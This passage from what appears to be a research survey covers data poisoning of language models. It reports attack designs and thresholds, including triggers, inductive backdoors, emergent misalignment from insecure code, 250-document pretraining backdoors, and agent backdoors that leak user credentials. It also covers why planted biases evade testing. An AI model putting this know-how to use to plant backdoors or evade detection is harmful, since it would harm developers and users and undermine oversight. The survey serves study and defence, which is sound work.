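The target appeared in 38.8 percent of poems on average over all models and settings. In the setting that suited it best, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 percent. On unrelated tasks the target appeared in 0.47 percent of answers, and scores on three standard capability tests changed by about 1 point. Details of the design mattered more than the size of the model:

| Design of the poisoned examples | Average attack success rate |
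|---|---|
| Fixed target, mentioned once | 26.0% |
| Fixed target, mentioned five times | 57.7% |
| Any year, mentioned five times | 77.9% |
| Any person's name, mentioned five times | 12.7% |

The result for years shows that models can learn a rule instead of a word. The ten poisoned poems contained seven different years in total, but models used 39 different years on average, and 82 percent of the years in their output had never appeared in the poisoned data. With people's names, models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

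Several features of this set-up favour the attacker. The clean data contains no poems, so the ten poisoned ones are the model's only examples of the task. A victim who fine-tunes a model to write poems would presumably include clean ones. The success rate also counts every poem that contains the target, without subtracting how often an unpoisoned model would mention, say, an animal. On the other two writing tasks in the benchmark, average success was 22.0 and 12.3 percent.

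The training method made an even larger difference. The attack succeeded 43.1 percent of the time with LoRA but 4.7 percent of the time when training updated all the weights. Sun and colleagues attribute this to LoRA concentrating the changes in fewer directions. But they trained the LoRA versions with a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA.

### When narrow data changes the whole model

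Some narrow datasets change a model's behaviour far beyond the dataset's subject, unlike the slants described so far. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as recommending a hired killer to someone tired of a spouse. On a set of eight questions, 20 percent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. They selected the eight questions, so the percentages don't indicate how often a user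 would get such answers in practice.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not only the content of the code. A model can fit the original data by writing flawed code or, more broadly, by acting like an assistant that harms its users, and the training loss does not penalise the broader solution. When the user requests the flaw, the assistant is being helpful, so the broader solution no longer fits the data.

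Studies of models' internal activity support this account. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and others that found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern of activity, which then appears when the model answers unrelated questions. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or number sequences with sinister associations has also produced broad misalignment. Numbers written by a misaligned model can pass on the trait even after filtering for such associations, according to *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Incorrect text written by people also caused broad misalignment in Wang's experiments, though the affected models were often incoherent as well. Enough honest errors in the training data could therefore misalign a model as well as teach it false facts.

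Emergent misalignment is seriously limited as a poisoning attack because it can require a large share of harmful data. When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless examples, the effect appeared only once at least 75 percent of the code was insecure, far more than an attacker who can add 1 percent of a dataset could supply. A smaller share can work if the harmful examples have a common feature that the rest lack, but the model then tends to behave harmfully only when that feature is present. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used a dataset in which about 30 percent of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest, which act as contrast examples, were safe recipes for other dishes. They treat the resulting harmful behaviour as hidden behind its topic.

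Researchers can predict part of how far such an effect will spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps to predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) relates the rate of unsafe behaviour inside the training domain, p_in, to the rate outside it, p_out:

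Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a · Φ⁻¹(p_in) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 1.28. The slope a measures how readily the behaviour spreads. With the made-up values a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, a rate of 90 percent inside the domain would correspond to 70 percent outside it, and 50 percent to 31 percent. Neither LoRA nor weight decay, two common ways to limit how much fine-tuning changes a model, altered the relationship much.

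This regularity helps once someone knows which behaviour to measure, but it doesn't show which behaviour an unfamiliar dataset will produce. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) acknowledges that generalisation has repeatedly surprised researchers.

### Inductive backdoors

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (December 2025) fine-tuned models on data that, unlike insecure code, looks harmless. In one experiment, the model learned to give outdated names for bird species. It then behaved as if it were the 19th century even in conversations that had nothing to do with birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Kutsyk and Zieliński obtained a similar result on another model, Qwen3-14B, which gave nationalist answers after training on old German names for cities, although the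 data contained no such answers.

Another dataset consisted of 90 biographical details, such as a taste for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and not enough to identify anyone, but together they matched the life of Adolf Hitler. The fine-tuned model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Pretraining had already connected the details to one person, so adopting his persona was a simple way to fit all 90. The attack also worked with only 3 percent biographical examples when the researchers gave them distinctive formatting and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary, well-behaved examples. The persona then appeared only with that formatting, which turned the bias into a backdoor.

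With an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from a pattern in the training examples, and neither has to appear among them. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on benevolent goals that fit the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it took on the murderous goals of the original character. In another test, number codes in the prompts corresponded to US presidents, and the researchers left two presidents out of the training data. Some of the trained models responded to the codes for those two presidents by acting as them, while others, which differed only in their random seed, did not.

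Fu and colleagues had earlier found a simpler form of this generalisation. They poisoned preference examples labelled 2024 and 2025 and left those labelled 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was 28 for 2026, which did not appear in the data. The model had learned the unhelpful behaviour from the training data, but it had extended the trigger to later years.

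A reviewer who checked the bird names or biographical details one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them. But the attacker has to find a pattern the model already knows from pretraining and hope the model generalises from it in the intended direction. The differences between random seeds suggest that this would take trial and error, preferably on a copy of the victim's model.

### Why a bias is harder to test for

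Once a tester has a candidate trigger for a backdoor, checking it is simple, because the same model without the trigger provides the comparison:

backdoor effect = P(behaviour | x with trigger) − P(behaviour | x)

For a planted bias, the comparison requires a second model:

bias effect = P_poisoned(slant | x) − P_clean(slant | x)

The tester can observe the first term by asking ordinary questions. Observing the second requires a model trained on the same data without the poison, and a victim who could build that model would already know which examples to remove. The model from before fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute, since legitimate fine-tuning also changes what a model recommends.

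The effects can also be small. A tester who has the trigger for a backdoor that works 90 percent of the time can confirm it within a few prompts. Suppose instead that poisoning raises the share of answers recommending a brand from 10 to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs nearly 700 answers each from the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one, and that tests only one brand and one kind of question. A tester who checked 1,000 topics at the same significance level would expect about 50 false alarms even if nobody had poisoned anything.

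Standard tests mainly detect crude attacks. Halloran and Bhatt point out that ordinary safety benchmarks can expose trigger-free poisoning that makes a model comply with harmful requests. But a planted preference for one airline would not affect those scores, and the poisoned models in PoisonForge performed almost normally on general capability tests.

Much less is known about what planted biases do to people. Yan and colleagues, Fu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues all measured the text that models produced, either by having another model judge it or by searching for particular words. None of them tested whether readers noticed the slant, changed their opinions or bought anything. Betley and colleagues caution that their misalignment scores may not predict practical harm. If 40 percent of a model's answers about a politician were negative, the effect would depend on how many users ask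 about that politician, how strong the slant is in a typical answer and what else those users read, none of which these experiments measured.

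## How poisoning a large model differs from poisoning a small one

Researchers worked out the basic ideas of data poisoning on classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Most of these ideas also apply to large language models. The main exception is the practice of stating how much data an attacker can poison as a share of the training data, which seems to be misleading for backdoors.

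### Poisoning a classifier

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) traces the neural-network backdoor to BadNets, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that a network could respond to an attacker's trigger while behaving normally on clean inputs. In 2017, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor through the data, without access to the training process.

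In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of attack on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on a set that included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. Afterwards the network classified nearly every patched image of those digits as a 7. Success is easy to define here because the network has one task and ten possible outputs.

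In a clean-label attack, every added example has its correct label. Bowen and colleagues describe a region of inputs where two classes are equally common. Suppose a spam filter's training data contains 100 borderline emails, half of them spam, and an attacker adds 100 harmless borderline emails. Now 150 of the 200 borderline emails are harmless, so the filter will tend to put the chance that a borderline email is harmless at 75 percent instead of 50. If the data had contained 10,000 borderline emails, the same 100 additions would have moved the figure only to 50.5 percent. Poison share is the right measure for this attack, because the effect of the added examples depends on how many clean examples of the same kind are in the data.

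An attacker can also put a trigger on correctly labelled images. Clarke and colleagues point out that the network may then ignore the trigger, since the image itself is enough to predict the label. Turner and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by weakening the natural features of the poisoned images.

Backdoors in classifiers didn't need a large share of the data either. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports that tens of poisoned examples were commonly enough in the early studies. In a benchmark with a fixed 50,000 images, 50 poisoned images are always 0.1 percent of the data, so researchers had little reason to ask whether the count or the percentage mattered. The difference became important once developers trained ever larger models on ever more data.

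### What changes with a language model

A poisoned classifier can only output one of its existing labels, but a language model can produce any text. An attacker can therefore plant a refusal, a change of language or a command to another program, and the behaviour need not appear in full in the training data. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful requests that ended in a trigger word, each answered with a single word of agreement. They added ordinary instructions and other harmful requests answered with refusals, so the data contained no harmful answers. When given new harmful requests with the trigger, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters often wrote the word of agreement and then a harmful answer, in up to about 80 percent of cases. GPT-3.5 mostly wrote only the word of agreement.

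On average, the trigger made harmful answers about five times as common. If that ratio held at the top of the range, the models would have complied with about 16 percent of harmful requests without the trigger, which an ordinary safety test would probably catch.

A language model performs many tasks, so a backdoor can spread to tasks the attacker never poisoned. Wan and colleagues found this in the older instruction-following models they tested. Classifiers show a weaker form of this. In the training set that Clarke and colleagues used, the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 never carried the trigger patch, yet the network classified 9.8 percent of patched images of those digits as a 7.

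Language models do not always spread a backdoor in this way. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studied coding agents built on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. When 10 percent or less of the training data was poisoned, the attack sometimes worked on test cases similar to that data but never on unfamiliar ones. At higher shares it also worked on unfamiliar cases, but mostly because the poisoned examples included written reasoning about the trigger. Without that reasoning, success on those cases nearly disappeared.

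A language model also goes through several training stages, often at different organisations. Later training can weaken the effects of earlier data, so the order of poisoned and clean examples matters as well as their number. A fine-tuned model also inherits abilities and behaviours from the model it started from. This is probably why the same one-word answers had such different effects on Llama and GPT-3.5, which Tan and colleagues attribute to GPT-3.5's stronger safety training. Building on someone else's model was already a concern with classifiers, and the subtitle of the BadNets paper refers to the machine-learning supply chain. The concern is greater now because so many products start from a few pretrained models.

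### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Larger language models generally learn more from each example, so fewer poisoned examples might be enough to corrupt them. Early evidence for this was mixed. When Wan and colleagues poisoned three sizes of one model, the 770-million-parameter version misclassified about 40 percent of the targeted texts, while the 3-billion and 11-billion versions misclassified nearly all. But in their other experiment, the largest model was the least affected.

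Bowen and colleagues ran a much larger test on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. The poison took three forms: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile commentary on Joe Biden, and code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave a certain year. Only the last is a backdoor. The team trained every model for five passes over the data, using a memory-saving form of LoRA.

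A judging model and some automatic checks scored the answers, with 1 as the most harmful or biased result. The outcome was the rise in this score since before fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues then estimated how this rise depended on size:

rise in score = α + β · log(number of parameters)

The intercept α varied with the model series and the poison share. A positive β means larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. The table gives the estimates after five passes, with a separate estimate for Google's Gemma-2 series.

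| Poisoned examples | β, all series | p-value | β, Gemma-2 | Probability that Gemma-2's trend is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Hostile commentary on Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Flawed code in a certain year | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on the harmful requests and 0.09 more on Biden. These are moderate effects on scales that run from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1 respectively. The backdoor result is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance. The evidence that size matters is therefore strongest for poisoning without a trigger, and weaker for backdoors than the study's general conclusion suggests.

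In most series larger models were more vulnerable, but in Gemma-2 they seem to have been less so. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this, and singling out the most unusual of eight series after seeing the results exaggerates how unusual it is. The Gemma-2 figures above are corrected for this. One possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Another is that the small Gemma-2 models are unusually vulnerable, as the 2-billion-parameter version was compared with other models of its size. Without Gemma-2, the size trend is significant in nearly every test, including the backdoor. But excluding the one series with the opposite trend is a poor reason to be more confident, and an average of three models per series provides little evidence about any single series.

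Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may learn faster from any example, or fine-tuning may undo their safety training more easily. They suggest comparing harmful with harmless behaviours to tell these explanations apart. In two of the three tests, the clean examples were passages from books. They included no refusals or neutral answers about Biden to counteract the poisoned examples, though a developer's real fine-tuning data might contain both.

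Later studies have not settled how much size matters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attack success rose with every increase in size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and report high attack success rates. They poisoned 10 percent of the training data for most of these models, so their results show that large models can be backdoored but not that they need fewer poisoned examples than small ones. A developer should not expect size to protect a model, but size alone is also a poor guide to how vulnerable it is.

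### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Bowen and colleagues kept the total size of their poisoned datasets the same, so poison count and poison share always rose together. Souly and colleagues separated the two. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as the 0.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues used in 2024. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Such an attack would seem less realistic for larger models.

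The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal, comes from a 2022 study of how best to divide computing power between model size and data. They trained each size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, which makes 12 combinations. For the two smaller sizes, they repeated all three poison counts with half and double the usual data, which adds another 12. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

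Souly and colleagues planted a deliberately crude behaviour, training the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then random tokens. They measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. A perplexity of N means that each token is about as hard to predict as a random pick from N equally likely options. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

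With 250 documents, every model size acquired the backdoor, with an average rise above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, none did. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents make up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, and the attack still worked. The average of 1,680 tokens per document looks high for documents with 400 to 900 random tokens, perhaps because a different tokenizer splits random text into more tokens. A lower average would make the share even smaller.

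Model size made some difference, particularly near the minimum number of poisoned documents needed. In the curves Anthropic published with its summary of the study, the 2-billion-parameter models given 250 poisoned documents began to produce gibberish after about 45 percent of training, when they had trained on roughly 110 of those documents. The smallest models began only after about 75 percent, or roughly 190 documents. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly overlap. Larger models therefore needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest ones, and possibly somewhat fewer.

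Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent and found that the attack was similarly successful when the model had seen the same number of them. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch (the examples used for one update of the weights) made each one less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that packing a batch uses many poisoned examples in a single update.

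### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of data in their fine-tuning experiments. For the Llama backdoor described earlier, they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 and then 100,000 examples, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo likewise needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. Ninety examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset but 0.09 percent of the largest.

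The extra clean data did have a small effect. Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to the Llama results, in which S is the attack success rate, k the poison count and n the total number of examples:

S = 0.86 · n^(−(0.86^k))

With 20 poisoned examples, the equation gives 61 percent success in a dataset of 1,000 and 49 percent in one of 100,000. The attacker needs only about three or four more poisoned examples to reach 61 percent in the larger dataset. The equation only summarizes the trend. Its result can't exceed 86 percent, although at least one of the models reached 96, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data about as well.

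The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success fell from 90 to 20 when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 16 times as high. Even for one behaviour on one model, a victim's routine choice of settings can change the minimum number of poisoned examples several times over.

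The order of the data also mattered. In the main experiments, Souly and colleagues shuffled poisoned and clean examples together. When they put all the poisoned examples first and continued on clean data alone, the backdoor's success rate fell close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Putting the poisoned examples last worked well with 100 or more of them but failed with 20, even though 20 could leave a partial backdoor when they came first. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. When the learning rate shrank during training, poisoned examples at the end had little effect, presumably because the last updates are very small.

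Clean pretraining after the poison was less effective at removing the backdoor that made Pythia switch to German. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, over at least 1,700 further steps, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Meanwhile, the model stopped reacting to similar but incorrect triggers, which would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

Training directly against the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions answered in English, and 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 percent. The same training brought Pythia's close to zero. But they knew what they had planted, and a developer who didn't know that the hidden behaviour was a switch to German would have no particular reason to write those examples.

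### Why clean data may do little to dilute a backdoor

The earlier account of training suggests an explanation, though it is still a hypothesis: clean examples without the trigger hardly affect what the model has learned about it. Consider a very simple model in which the probability of the planted behaviour is

p = σ(b + w · t)

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, b sets the model's ordinary tendency, w is the effect of the trigger, and σ turns any number into a probability. The update to w from one training example is proportional to

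(y − p) · t

where y is 1 if the example shows the planted behaviour and 0 otherwise. For a clean example, t is 0, so the update to w is exactly zero whether the dataset holds a thousand clean examples or a billion. Clean examples can only lower b. If b is −7 and w is 10, the planted behaviour has a probability of about 0.1 percent without the trigger and 95 percent with it. If many more clean examples push b down to −8, the second figure falls to 88 percent. This would be the kind of small effect that Souly and colleagues observed.

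In a real network, the weights that store the trigger's association also serve other purposes, so training on clean data can disturb the association without directly opposing it. This may be why a backdoor fades when clean training comes afterwards but survives when the same clean data is mixed with the poisoned examples. In a mixed dataset, the poisoned examples keep recurring and restore the association. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the 20-example result described above doesn't fit it neatly.

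Some clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular name, which served as the trigger. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned on them alone still answered everyone in English. When they added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model responded in German to 72 percent of questions that mentioned the trigger name and to none of the comparison prompts. The effect depends on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated text written by a copy of itself that has the trait.

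Other experiments in the study do not rely on that unusual route. With the bird-name data described earlier, training on 600 examples with outdated names made at most 10 percent of triggered answers sound like the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with names still in use raised this to 72 percent in Qwen3-8B and 77 percent in Gemma-3-4b-it. The small digit classifier behaved similarly. After Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the trigger, the classifier read 60.5 percent of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, up from 9.8 percent.

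Their proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The task and the trigger always appear together, and the model finds it easier to attach the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule this out, which leaves the trigger. In their simplified regression model, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

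Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to attaching the trait to the task, and c represents its resistance to attaching the trait to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3 percent without clean data. It rises to 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples but stays at 3 percent if the clean examples are unrelated. This is consistent with the number-list experiment, in which general instruction data had no effect on its own.

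Clarke and colleagues treat this model as a hypothesis, and it fails in some cases. For instance, it can't explain why enough poisoned lists planted the behaviour in Gemma without any clean data. Their language-model experiments also used only two small models. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### When the share still matters

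Clean data should weaken a planted bias more than a backdoor, because a bias has no trigger to separate it from ordinary examples. If a dataset contains 50 hostile answers about a politician and 5,000 neutral ones, both groups answer the same sort of question and push the model in opposite directions. Unrelated data, such as cooking recipes, would presumably do much less. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Schrodi and colleagues that is consistent with this prediction. When a quarter of the training text came from a model without the trait, subliminal learning of that trait nearly disappeared. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their count rule may not apply to biases.

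Share also seems to be the right measure for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately follows

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where ε is the poison share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. They prove that in a simple, smooth case a would be 2, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They used higher poison shares than backdoor studies do, since damaging a model's ability in general takes far more bad text than teaching it one conditional response.

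### How many examples are enough

The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants. The results below come from experiments with different models and definitions of success, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Enough | Clean or total data tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 0.6–13 billion parameters | 250 documents; 100 failed | 6–260 billion tokens |
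| Switch to German, fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 examples | 1,000–100,000 examples in total |
| One-word agreement, fine-tuning (Tan and colleagues) | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | About 50 examples | 1,000–10,000 examples in total |
| Hidden theft of credentials, fine-tuning (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Usually about 1,000 examples; fewer than 750 failed | 795–3,181 clean examples |

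The last row comes from *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent was trained to carry out the user's request but also send the user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached a certain year. The researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. The attack always failed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and 750 did not work reliably even when they made up 49 percent of the data. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples more closely than their share of the data. But this attack needed many times more poisoned examples than the German switch, so an attacker who can add only a few dozen may be unable to train a model to perform a more complicated behaviour.

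Near the threshold, chance played a large part. Four runs with the same data and nearly the same training loss had success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 percent. A developer could not have told these runs apart by watching the loss.

In these experiments, when the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misfired on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models misfired that rarely. An attacker who adds too much poison therefore risks revealing the backdoor, and the victim's clean data helps to hide it.

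Two sets with the same number of poisoned examples can also differ greatly in strength. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples were poisoned. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, success rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Examples can duplicate or complement each other, so a set's strength can't be found by adding up the effects of its individual examples. Choosing 9 examples from a pool of 900 gives about 10²¹ possible sets. To find strong sets, they trained a second model on the results of a few hundred trial runs to predict which sets would work. An attacker who can add a few examples but can't imitate the victim's training would struggle to do the same, but a defender who tests only one random set may still greatly underestimate the danger.

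### Limits of the 250-document result

The pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. The two open recipes from the start of this report train models of similar size on up to 5.9 and 7.1 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as much. Souly and colleagues doubled the data for their two smaller models and the attack still worked, but current developers use far more than double. The number of poisoned documents needed might stay nearly constant over that range or rise slowly, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

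Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours, and Anthropic's summary says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex ones, such as planting flaws in code. Pallakonda and colleagues have since found that the number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their share of the data for one complex behaviour, but they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold and tested a single small model. The thresholds in the table do not establish safety limits for other attacks.

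None of the pretrained models went through realistic post-training. The simulated version for Pythia consisted of ordinary instruction tuning followed by examples that directly countered the planted behaviour, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. It is still unknown whether 250 documents could plant a behaviour that reaches the users of a finished chatbot, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack of that kind.

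The number of poisoned documents may not be an attacker's main difficulty. Anthropic notes that someone who could guarantee one poisoned web page a place in the training data could always make the page longer. In its view, the main obstacle is getting material the attacker controls into a dataset at all.

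## Who can put data into a fine-tuning set

Who can put data into a fine-tuning set depends on where the developer gets the examples. A developer may download them, pay people to write them, collect them from users, generate them with another model, or record agents at work. A developer can also inherit poisoning by starting from a model or adapter that someone else trained.

### Public datasets

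Almost anyone can publish a dataset on a public repository, and some shared datasets accept contributions from strangers. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, describe contributing to a trusted open dataset as a practical way to poison fine-tuning data. The usual checks are a maintainer's review, automatic filters and the dataset's reputation. Filters typically remove duplicates, broken formatting and offensive text, and a careful attacker can avoid all three.

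An attacker who poisons a public dataset can't choose who downloads it or how much of it they use. If the attacker places 200 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000 and a developer trains on a random 20,000, about 40 of the poisoned examples will be in the developer's sample. That is fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sampling from large public sets gives a developer some accidental protection, though not against an attacker who contributes ten times as many poisoned examples.

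Data can also change after a developer has chosen it. Some large datasets consist of files on many separate servers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that whoever controls one of those servers, perhaps after buying its expired web address, can replace the files on it. This probably matters more for pretraining and image collections than for text fine-tuning, where a dataset usually fits in a few files on one host.

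### Annotators and users

Annotators are paid to write prompts and answers or to rank answers. Many work through a labelling company, so the developer may not know who they are. Common checks include giving the same item to several people, hiding test questions with known answers among the real ones, and reviewing a sample of the work. Comparing annotators can expose someone who swaps labels on shared items, but it does little against someone who writes original prompts, because nobody else has answered them.

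Reviewing a random sample of the data helps only if the reviewer recognises poisoned examples. Suppose one annotator writes 100 poisoned examples in a set of 20,000, and a reviewer reads a random 2 percent of the set. The reviewer has an 87 percent chance of reading at least one poisoned example. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten as suspicious, the chance of catching the annotator falls to about 18 percent.

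Rando and Tramèr's simulated annotator had to poison 5 percent of the data. Most individuals would not supply enough of a dataset to do that, but a contractor who supplies a large part of it could.

Users have the easiest access, since they need only an account. Some developers train on ratings, such as a thumbs-up on an answer, or on stored conversations. The user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer, so an attacker has to get the model to produce a bad answer and then rate it highly. A developer can make this harder by limiting how many ratings it uses from one account and discarding ratings from accounts that behave alike.

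The annotator in Rando and Tramèr's experiment had similar powers, so their result is a rough guide to this route too. Poisoning 5 percent of a million ratings would mean submitting 50,000, which would take a large network of fake accounts. But Rando and Tramèr varied the share of poisoned ratings within a single dataset, so their experiment can't show whether the share or the number mattered. If the number matters, as it did in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, far fewer than 50,000 might be enough.

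### Text written by other models

Other models now generate much of the data used for fine-tuning, including both answers in each Olmo 3 preference pair. Anyone who supplies the generating model or controls what it reads can influence what the fine-tuned model learns.

Developers usually check generated text by its result, keeping a solution if the answer is right or a recording of an agent if it finished its task. This removes failures, but a poisoned example can complete the task and also do something else. Reading the text may not reveal the problem either. In "Subliminal Learning", models picked up traits from another model by training on lists of numbers it had generated, though the numbers had no apparent connection to those traits. This effect depends on the two models being closely related, so a developer who knows which model wrote the data can tell whether it is a risk.

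### Recorded actions of agents

An agent is trained on recordings that alternate between an observation, such as a web page or a tool's output, and the action that followed, such as a click. A developer can buy or download recordings, pay people to make them, or have a stronger "teacher" agent produce them for a cheaper "student". If a teacher produces them, the owner of any website or tool it uses can influence the training data.

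In October 2025, researchers at ServiceNow, a software company, and several Canadian universities tested attacks on this process. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, considered three attackers:

- a data supplier who adds poisoned recordings to the fine-tuning set (direct poisoning)
- a model supplier who releases a backdoored model for others to fine-tune (a backdoored base model)
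- the owner of a website or tool who tricks the teacher into making poisoned recordings (environment poisoning)

The planted behaviour was always to send confidential information about the user or the task to the attacker's server when the trigger appeared in something the agent read. The team used two standard tests for agents, τ-Bench (customer service with software tools) and WebArena (tasks on websites). Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

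Boisvert and colleagues tested direct poisoning with about 4,000 clean samples for τ-Bench and 45,000 for WebArena. For the web data, they copied clean examples, added an invisible page element containing the trigger, and replaced the agent's next action with one that leaked information. They kept the originals in the dataset as contrast examples.

| Test | Poison count | Poison share | Attack success rate |
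|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Above 0% (the lowest count with any success) |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

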